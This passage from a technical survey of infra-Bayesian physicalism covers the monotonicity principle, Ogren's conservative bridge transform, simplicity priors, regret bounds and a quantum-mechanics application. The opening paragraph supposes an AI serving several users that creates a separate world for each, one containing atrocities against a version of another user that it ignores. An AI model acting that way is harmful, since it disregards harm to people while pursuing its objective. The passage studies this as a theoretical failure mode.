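The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, one good and the others terrible. If one world has a loss of 0.1 and another 0.95, the AI's loss is 0.1, and it ignores the second world. Usually it would have no reason to create the second world. Kosoy and Appel found an exception, which arises when an AI serves several users and gives each a separate world. Alice's world might then contain atrocities against a version of Bob, and the AI would not count them against the compromise between its users.

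The problems might be milder for an AI that imitates people without having to learn their loss function. Kosoy and Appel concluded only that the principle might not cause serious harm in practice, and warned that they could easily have missed ways it could go wrong. Their argument about the choice between destruction and something worse is the weakest part of the estimate, because an agent's preferences matter most when its situation is already bad.

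### Hypotheses that can exclude a program

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a revision that removes the principle. He credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The revision starts by changing what counts as a hypothesis. Instead of deriving it from a joint belief about programs and physics, Ogren defines a *computationalist hypothesis* directly as an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (*y*, α), with two conditions:

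$$\operatorname{supp}\Theta\subseteq\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma,\qquad \chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\Theta\subseteq\Theta\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The condition on the left requires *y* to be in α. The condition on the right is the swapping test from the bridge transform, without the physical states. If physics leaves several computational universes possible, the hypothesis must allow any of them to be the true one. In Ogren's example, a hypothesis can't include the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes 7 × 9, for instance by running a calculator or arranging 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

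This still excludes hypotheses that let information leak from one program to another. Suppose a machine starts program *Q* only if program *P* prints 0. Anyone who could see whether *Q* was running would know whether *P* printed 0. The conditions imply that *P* is running too, or at least partly running if it has more than two possible outputs. They also imply that if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs either both or neither.

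But the conditions do not require α to be able to shrink. For a single program that prints 0 or 1, a hypothesis can allow only the cases (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). Swapping the outputs turns each case into the other, so the hypothesis passes the test. Under this hypothesis the program is certainly not running, a belief the original theory could not express.

### The conservative bridge transform

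The agent still needs a way to get from physics to a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren calls the 2021 construction the *liberal* bridge transform and defines a *conservative* one, which starts from the same set of contributions but discards many of them.

He decides which ones to discard using what he calls the information order. One contribution is below another if you can turn the first into the second by enlarging α in some of the cases, without changing the output or the physical state, and perhaps adding some probability. A contribution is maximal if no other in the set is above it. Maximal contributions therefore treat as few facts as possible as settled by physics.

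The conservative transform works as follows:

1. Apply the liberal transform and keep only the maximal contributions.
2. Apply every possible swap of computational universes to them, deleting the cases in which *y* is no longer in α.
3. Add all mixtures and limits of the results, and all smaller contributions.

The swaps ensure that the result is a computationalist hypothesis, and the last step makes it an ultracontribution. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program does not run unless the physical hypothesis contains a reason it must run.

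Take the lamp that is stuck on dark, together with Knightian uncertainty about whether the program prints 0 or 1. The liberal transform allows any probabilities for the four cases in this table, as long as they sum to at most one:

| Output | α | Is the program running? | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | yes | allowed | excluded |
| 0 | {0, 1} | no | allowed | allowed |
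| 1 | {1} | yes | allowed | excluded |
| 1 | {0, 1} | no | allowed | allowed |

If a contribution puts any probability on (0, {0}), moving that probability to (0, {0, 1}) gives a contribution that is still in the set and higher in the information order. The same goes for (1, {1}). The maximal contributions therefore divide a total probability of one between the second and fourth rows. Swapping outputs only moves probability between these two rows, so the conservative transform never puts probability back on the other rows.

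Both transforms give the same result for the lamp that displays the program's output. The liberal transform allows only (0, {0}) with a dark lamp and (1, {1}) with a lit one, so there is nothing to discard and the program is certainly running.

The noisy lamp falls in between. Under the liberal transform, the probability that its program is running can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Under the conservative transform, it is exactly 0.5 in every contribution whose total probability is 1. An agent that dislikes the program must still allow for a probability of 4/7, because one maximal contribution has a total below 1 and gives the program that probability of running. But the agent no longer has to treat the program as certain to run.

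### What the revision keeps

Ogren proves that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some physical hypothesis, so the new method can produce any belief that the definition allows. Applying the conservative transform to a computationalist hypothesis, with α treated as the physical state, returns the same hypothesis.

A weighted mixture of computationalist hypotheses is also computationalist, and so is the set of contributions they have in common. Mixing also preserved the original condition, that a hypothesis stay the same under the bridge transform, but not every such combination did. Ogren considers these properties weak evidence that the definition is natural, since a concept with no such rules would be a poor tool for studying agents.

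An agent whose loss function already obeys the monotonicity principle behaves the same under either transform. Its loss never falls when α grows, so the liberal transform's worst case is always among the maximal contributions, which the conservative transform keeps. The rule for comparing policies does not change this, because a larger α instantiates fewer histories and so leaves fewer actions on which the agent has to match the policy. Given the same selfish loss, a selfish physicalist therefore still agrees with an ordinary Cartesian agent when there is a clean boundary, as in the 2021 result.

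The revision mainly gives the designer more freedom in choosing a loss function. In the earlier example, one robot's history had a loss of 0.2 and another's had a loss of 0.7, and the original theory counted only the 0.2. The designer can now use the average, 0.45, or the loss of the worst-off robot, 0.7. Two robots with identical histories still count as one. The designer can also assign non-existence a loss of 0.5, so that the robot prefers being switched off to a life with a loss of 0.9.

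Ogren thinks physicalist agents can now also avoid mindcrime, which is the harm an agent might do to a simulated person by thinking about that person in enough detail. Such an agent can use rough rules to estimate how someone would react to something painful, without doing the exact calculation, which would amount to running the experience. However, if it avoids mindcrime too strictly, it might never run the programs it needs to learn from. Ogren suggests that its designers might have to let it ignore the problem on a single trusted computer.

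### What the revision gives up

The warning from 2021 was correct about refinement. Ogren gives an example in which making a hypothesis more definite adds a new possibility to its conservative transform, and the stuck lamp is another. While the robot has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output, the conservative transform implies that the program is certainly not running. If the robot then rules out one output by adding to its hypothesis that the output is 0, the only remaining case is (0, {0}), and the transform implies that the program is certainly running.

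Under the liberal transform, the program "might" have been running all along, so the robot did not have to retract anything. Ogren observes that if a hypothesis allows every combination of programs and physics, the liberal transform preserves this ignorance about how they are connected, whereas the conservative transform turns it into a confident claim that physics and computation are unconnected. Under the conservative transform, a robot with a complete printout of its room, but no idea how the room depends on any program, would conclude that the room runs no programs, including its own.

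Compatibility with more detailed physical descriptions also fails. Suppose the robot discovers that the voltage of a wire behind the stuck lamp always matches the program's output. The program is certainly running if the description includes the wire, but if the robot leaves the wire out, the conservative transform implies that the program certainly isn't running.

A better definition would not avoid this because, as Kosoy argued when defending the original transform, any description might have left out something like the wire. No transform can both be consistent across levels of detail and establish that a program is not running.

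The liberal transform is safer if a physical hypothesis may leave something out, while the conservative transform suits a hypothesis meant to be complete. Ogren proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. Such a list could decide between the two definitions or replace both, but people who disagree about refinement would probably disagree about the list too.

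Kosoy and Appel's other warning, about learning, is harder to assess. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding physical events that depend on the program's output, but no observation can make the agent confident that the program isn't running anywhere. This limits what anyone could prove about such an agent's ability to learn, even with the new definitions.

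The robot that wanted to switch off the machine shows what this means in practice. It now has two hypotheses. In one, the program runs only on the machine, and in the other it also runs somewhere hidden, with no effect on anything the robot can observe. Suppose their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the robot leaves the machine on, its loss is 1 either way. If it pays 0.2 to switch the machine off, its loss is 0.2 under the first hypothesis and still 1 under the second, taking 1 as the maximum, so its expected loss is

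$$0.7\times 0.2+0.3\times 1=0.44$$

and it pays. Under the original theory it would have had no reason to. But no amount of data will change the weights, so how much the robot is willing to pay depends permanently on its prior. If it has Knightian uncertainty about the hidden program instead of a weight, the worst case is a loss of 1 again and it leaves the machine running, as the critic's argument from 2023 would predict.

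## Priors, learning guarantees and quantum physics, 2022–2026

The 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) was not yet a theory of induction. It lacked a prior, which determines how much the robot will give up to switch off the machine. Kosoy and Appel wanted to give simpler hypotheses more weight, but they had not settled how to write down a physicalist hypothesis and measure its length. They had also defined the bridge transform only for a finite list of programs, and they had not proved that a physicalist agent learns anything.

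Kosoy has since worked on all these gaps. In January 2023 she described a way to allow infinitely many programs. She has also sketched a prior and proposed a definition of learning, without proving that any agent meets it. She now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism, because in it a physical theory has meaning only when combined with beliefs about computations.

### Infinitely many programs and a simplicity prior

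The swapping test, which considers every rule for replacing one computational universe with another, has a problem when the list of programs is infinite. Kosoy found that requiring the rules to be continuous was not enough. Her proposal also requires that each program's new output depend on only finitely many old outputs, and that each old output affect only finitely many new ones. For example, the rule "give every program the output that program 1 had" is continuous but excluded, because one old output affects infinitely many new ones. If the list is finite, every rule is still allowed. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the use of all possible rules in the finite case concise but not fully principled.

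A simplicity prior needs a language for writing hypotheses. Kosoy suggests writing each one as a machine that answers whether the physical world leaves a computational universe *y*′ possible when the programs' true outputs are *y*. The machine can consult two oracles, imaginary devices that look up programs' outputs, one according to *y* and the other according to *y*′. It may answer "no" only if the oracles have given different answers to some query. When *y*′ equals *y*, the oracles always agree, so the machine can never rule out the true outputs.

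The three lamps from the discussion of the bridge transform show how this works. Suppose the program prints 0.

| Lamp | What the machine does | α |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | always answers "yes" | {0, 1} |
| Display | looks up the program's output in both oracles and answers "no" if they differ | {0} |
| Noisy | tosses a fair coin, then acts like one of the two machines above | {0, 1} or {0}, with probability 1/2 each |

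The noisy lamp's program fails to run with probability 1/2, the highest value the original bridge transform allowed. Kosoy's machines can also read bits with Knightian uncertainty. If one of these bits replaced the coin, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

Such a machine could also contain laws of physics. It might simulate the room twice, once with each oracle, and answer "no" if the results differ. If the laws were simple, the hypothesis would be short, apart from the part specifying how the room depends on programs' outputs. Kosoy offers the machines only as an illustration of what a prior might look like, so they do not settle the 2023 reviewer's doubt that this part would be short.

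### Learning about computations

Even with a prior, an agent can learn only so much about the physical world, because some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, one leading to a charger and the other to a pit, and has no way to tell which is which. It can do no better than toss a coin, so compared with a robot that knew the answer, it loses half the value of its future in expectation, and no later experience makes up for that. Learning theorists call such situations traps. In a world with traps, no agent can be sure of doing nearly as well as one that knew the truth from the start.

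The robot can learn mathematics without risking a fall into a pit. If it is unsure what a program prints, it can run the program, and a bad guess wastes only time. Kosoy therefore proposes that a physicalist agent should learn facts about computations and keep a fixed prior about physics. The facts about computations include what the agent should do. Given a prior over what is behind the doors, calculation determines whether the robot should open one or first use some charge to listen for an echo. An agent that learns enough mathematics will therefore approximate the plan that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would derive from the same physical prior.

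The proposed agent has three parts:

- The Simulator is a computer that runs programs on request, including rough simulations of possible plans.
- The Learner chooses which programs to run and reads the results. At the end of a training phase, it writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller runs this program and is the only part with access to the robot's camera and wheels.

For each hypothesis about computations, Kosoy requires the Learner's loss to exceed the best achievable loss by no more than a bound that shrinks to zero as computing time increases. The bound can be larger for hypotheses that are more complex or take longer to test. The agent does not have to learn anything about programs that never finish. The excess loss must also be small conditional on the agent existing, so an agent can't meet the requirement merely by being unlikely to exist.

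The Learner must be able to choose at random. Suppose it wants to know how a plan turns out across a million simulated rooms but has time to check only a hundred. If it picks the hundred by a fixed rule, Murphy, the imaginary opponent, can make the plan work in exactly those rooms and fail in the others. Random choice prevents this but creates a problem when the agent has many copies. With a billion copies, some will almost certainly draw a misleading sample and learn the wrong lesson. Kosoy's definition deals with this by treating a policy leniently if its probabilities are close to those of a policy with a low loss.

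The definition also ignores the side effects of running the Simulator, such as the heat that destroys the prizes in Soares's example. Kosoy argues that one should judge an agent by its decisions, not by how it reaches them, and that an agent that has to worry about every experiment usually can't experiment without limit. She adds that the Learner has no access to outside observations during training, which makes it less likely that anything inside the Simulator could learn to do harm. But running the Simulator produces heat regardless of what the Learner can observe, and one reason for studying embedded agents was to account for such physical effects.

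A more basic limit is that the guarantee depends on the physical prior. A robot that starts out nearly certain that the left door is safe will correctly calculate that it should open it, and may fall into the pit, even though it has fully met the definition of learning. The quality of its physics therefore depends on a prior that has only been sketched.

### Regret bounds for Cartesian learners

Researchers have proved learning guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents in versions of the bandit problem, a simpler setting in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action (an "arm"), sees an outcome and receives a reward. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed probability distribution over rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead gives each arm a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. Each time the learner picks an arm, an adversary can choose any distribution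 from that arm's set.

If *h*\*(*x*) is the true credal set for arm *x* and *r*ₜ is the reward in round *t*, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P\in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

*V*\* is the reward per round that a learner could guarantee if it knew the credal sets but not what the adversary would do. Suppose a robot charges at one of two sockets each day. On average, socket A gives between 0.4 and 0.9 units and socket B gives between 0.5 and 0.6, so *V*\* is 0.5. If B gives 0.5 every day, a robot that always uses it has no regret, even if A would have given 0.9.

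This is a lenient standard, but a stricter one may be out of reach. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point to problems in which regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their own results cover tasks that consist of many episodes, each with several steps. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *T* episodes, they prove that regret is at most

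$$\tilde{O}\big(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\big)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for this setting grew as *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3). For a robot with 16 tiles, four moves and ten steps per episode, the new bound is lower after about 1,100 episodes, if one ignores constants and logarithms.

The algorithm behind this bound may take impractically long to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a narrower problem. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For instance, a hypothesis might require the robot's speedometer to show twice the motor setting on average, but place no constraint on its thermometer reading. The equations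 must also satisfy a technical condition that keeps their solutions from only touching the edge of the outcome ball.

A simple version of the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible. It starts with a very small region, so its estimates of the worst case are too optimistic. It picks the arm with the best estimated worst case, plays it *n* times and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Either the arm does about as well as expected, or the learner finds out something new, which can happen only a limited number of times. Longer blocks make the averages more accurate but waste more rounds on a bad arm, and the regret is about

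$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 make both terms equal to 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak improve on this with a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring other factors, that is 1,000 over a million rounds, or a thousandth of a unit per round. No learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so those extensions are unlikely to have an efficient learner.

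All these guarantees are for Cartesian agents. The designer fixes the set of actions, the set of outcomes and the function that turns outcomes into rewards, and the learner always sees the outcome. The hypotheses contain no computational universes, so the bridge transform doesn't apply to them. The results also avoid traps by starting every round or episode afresh, so damage to the agent in one episode doesn't carry over to the next. They are strong evidence that a learner can manage without a complete model of the world. They don't test Kosoy and Appel's claim that the extra bits of a bridge slow learning, because the bounds depend on the dimensions of the problem rather than the length of a hypothesis.

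### Quantum mechanics as a test case

The most developed application of IBP itself is to quantum mechanics. A quantum state determines only the probability of each measurement result, given by the Born rule. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement makes the state "collapse" to fit the result. According to the many-worlds interpretation, the state never collapses, and each possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. Kosoy objects that Copenhagen doesn't define expected utility for an agent that cares about things it doesn't observe, and that many-worlds has no rule of its own for the probabilities of observations.

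*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent as a policy with a memory tape. The agent and its environment together form one quantum system that never collapses. The post turns this system into a physicalist hypothesis as follows:

1. The computational universes are the agent's possible policies, with complete Knightian uncertainty about which one it follows.
2. A physical state lists the results of all possible measurements on the whole system, including the tape.
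3. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities of the results of each measurement taken separately.
4. The hypothesis allows any correlation between the results of different measurements.

For example, if two measurements each give 0 or 1 with equal probability, their results may always match, always differ, or match only some of the time. Quantum mechanics has no joint probabilities for some pairs of quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum, and the hypothesis does not specify any.

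The bridge transform then determines the histories on which the universe must run the agent. The original transform never rules out that a program is running, so the highest probability that the agent exists with a given history is always 1. The useful number is therefore the highest probability that the agent does not exist with that history.

Suppose the robot measures a quantum system with two equally likely results, 0 and 1, and goes left whatever it sees. Under Copenhagen, the probability that no robot sees a 0 is 1/2. The post shows that under IBP it is at most 1/3. Some measurement on the robot and the system together gives "yes" with probability 2/3 under this policy, but never gives "yes" under either of the two policies that go right after a 0. In a "yes" case, the swapping test therefore excludes those two policies from α. All the remaining policies go left after a 0, so the universe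 runs the robot on the history where it sees a 0 and goes left. This happens with probability at least 2/3.

The same argument applies to result 1. If each result is missing with probability at most 1/3, both are present with probability at least 1/3, so two robots with different memories can exist together. This makes IBP a kind of many-worlds interpretation. Kosoy adds that only some branches need to contain a copy of the agent, and that the theory gives the probabilities of which ones do.

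The two interpretations agree more closely about extreme probabilities. The post proves that if a set of histories is very unlikely under Copenhagen, the highest probability that no copy of the robot has any of them is close to 1, and if the set is very likely, this probability is close to 0. For example, if the robot repeats its measurement 1,000 times, the Copenhagen probability of 600 or more 1s is below one in a billion. Under IBP, the robot can be almost certain that no copy of it has such a record. A physicist testing the Born rule in an ordinary laboratory would therefore find what Copenhagen predicts.

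The interpretations can also disagree about how good a policy is, because a selfish physicalist counts only its best-off copy. If seeing a 1 has a loss of 1 and seeing a 0 has no loss, the expected loss is 1/2 under Copenhagen and at most 1/3 under IBP. The difference persists if the first result determines everything afterwards. But the post proves that if the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its observations completely identify the state of the environment, the best policy's average loss per step is the same in the long run under both interpretations, and a policy optimal for one is close to optimal for the other. The condition about moving between states excludes traps, as the episodes did in the regret bounds.

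The post also considers the Wigner's friend thought experiment. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If nothing collapsed inside, Wigner can predict his result with certainty. If the friend believes that her measurement caused a collapse, she expects Wigner to get either of two results with equal probability. When she wants Wigner to get a particular result, her best action can depend on which view she takes. Under IBP, she chooses the action that is best if there was no collapse, so she and Wigner no longer disagree. One commenter replied that the two disagree only about when the collapse occurred, not about what either measures, and that Copenhagen is therefore still consistent as a tool for prediction. This seems right, but it does not help a friend who has to choose an action based on what Wigner will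 see.

Kosoy called the work a milestone and said she had not been sure it would succeed until its author worked out the details. She added that someone needs to recheck the results for the version of IBP without the monotonicity principle. The conservative bridge transform can imply that a program is not running, so the numbers may change.

The model helps less with the robot's original problem, because it divides the universe into an agent and an environment in advance and specifies which measurement counts as the agent's observation. It also assumes that the universe's evolution depends on the agent's policy. The post acknowledges this and says a realistic version would need a "theory of origin" that explains how the agent arises from physics described without reference to it. One ingredient might be a measure of how much the physical world changes when the agent's policy changes. Nobody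 has formalized such a theory yet, so the result shows that IBP can handle quantum probabilities once someone has located the agent, but not that the agent could locate itself among quantum fields.

### Universal agents that predict their own actions

Recent work on embedded versions of AIXI takes a different approach, but it also does not supply the agent's location. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis describes the universe from the point of view of one particular "ego-agent", with its observation channel built in. The agent can also treat its own actions as evidence about the world. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can infer from its own decision to cooperate that the copy will cooperate too.

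Wyeth and Hutter study a similar agent, joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to a single string of alternating actions and percepts. They prove that it can fail in a simple world where each percept repeats the preceding action, if the actions follow a certain uncomputable sequence. A standard adjustment that makes the prior's probabilities sum to one removes this failure for all deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. The designer still decides in advance which symbols in the string are actions and which are percepts.

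Wyeth and Hutter leave IBP outside the scope of their paper as a more extreme departure from AIXI. Of the models they discuss, Orseau and Ring's goes furthest in removing the channel. In the model's most radical form, the agent is only some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.
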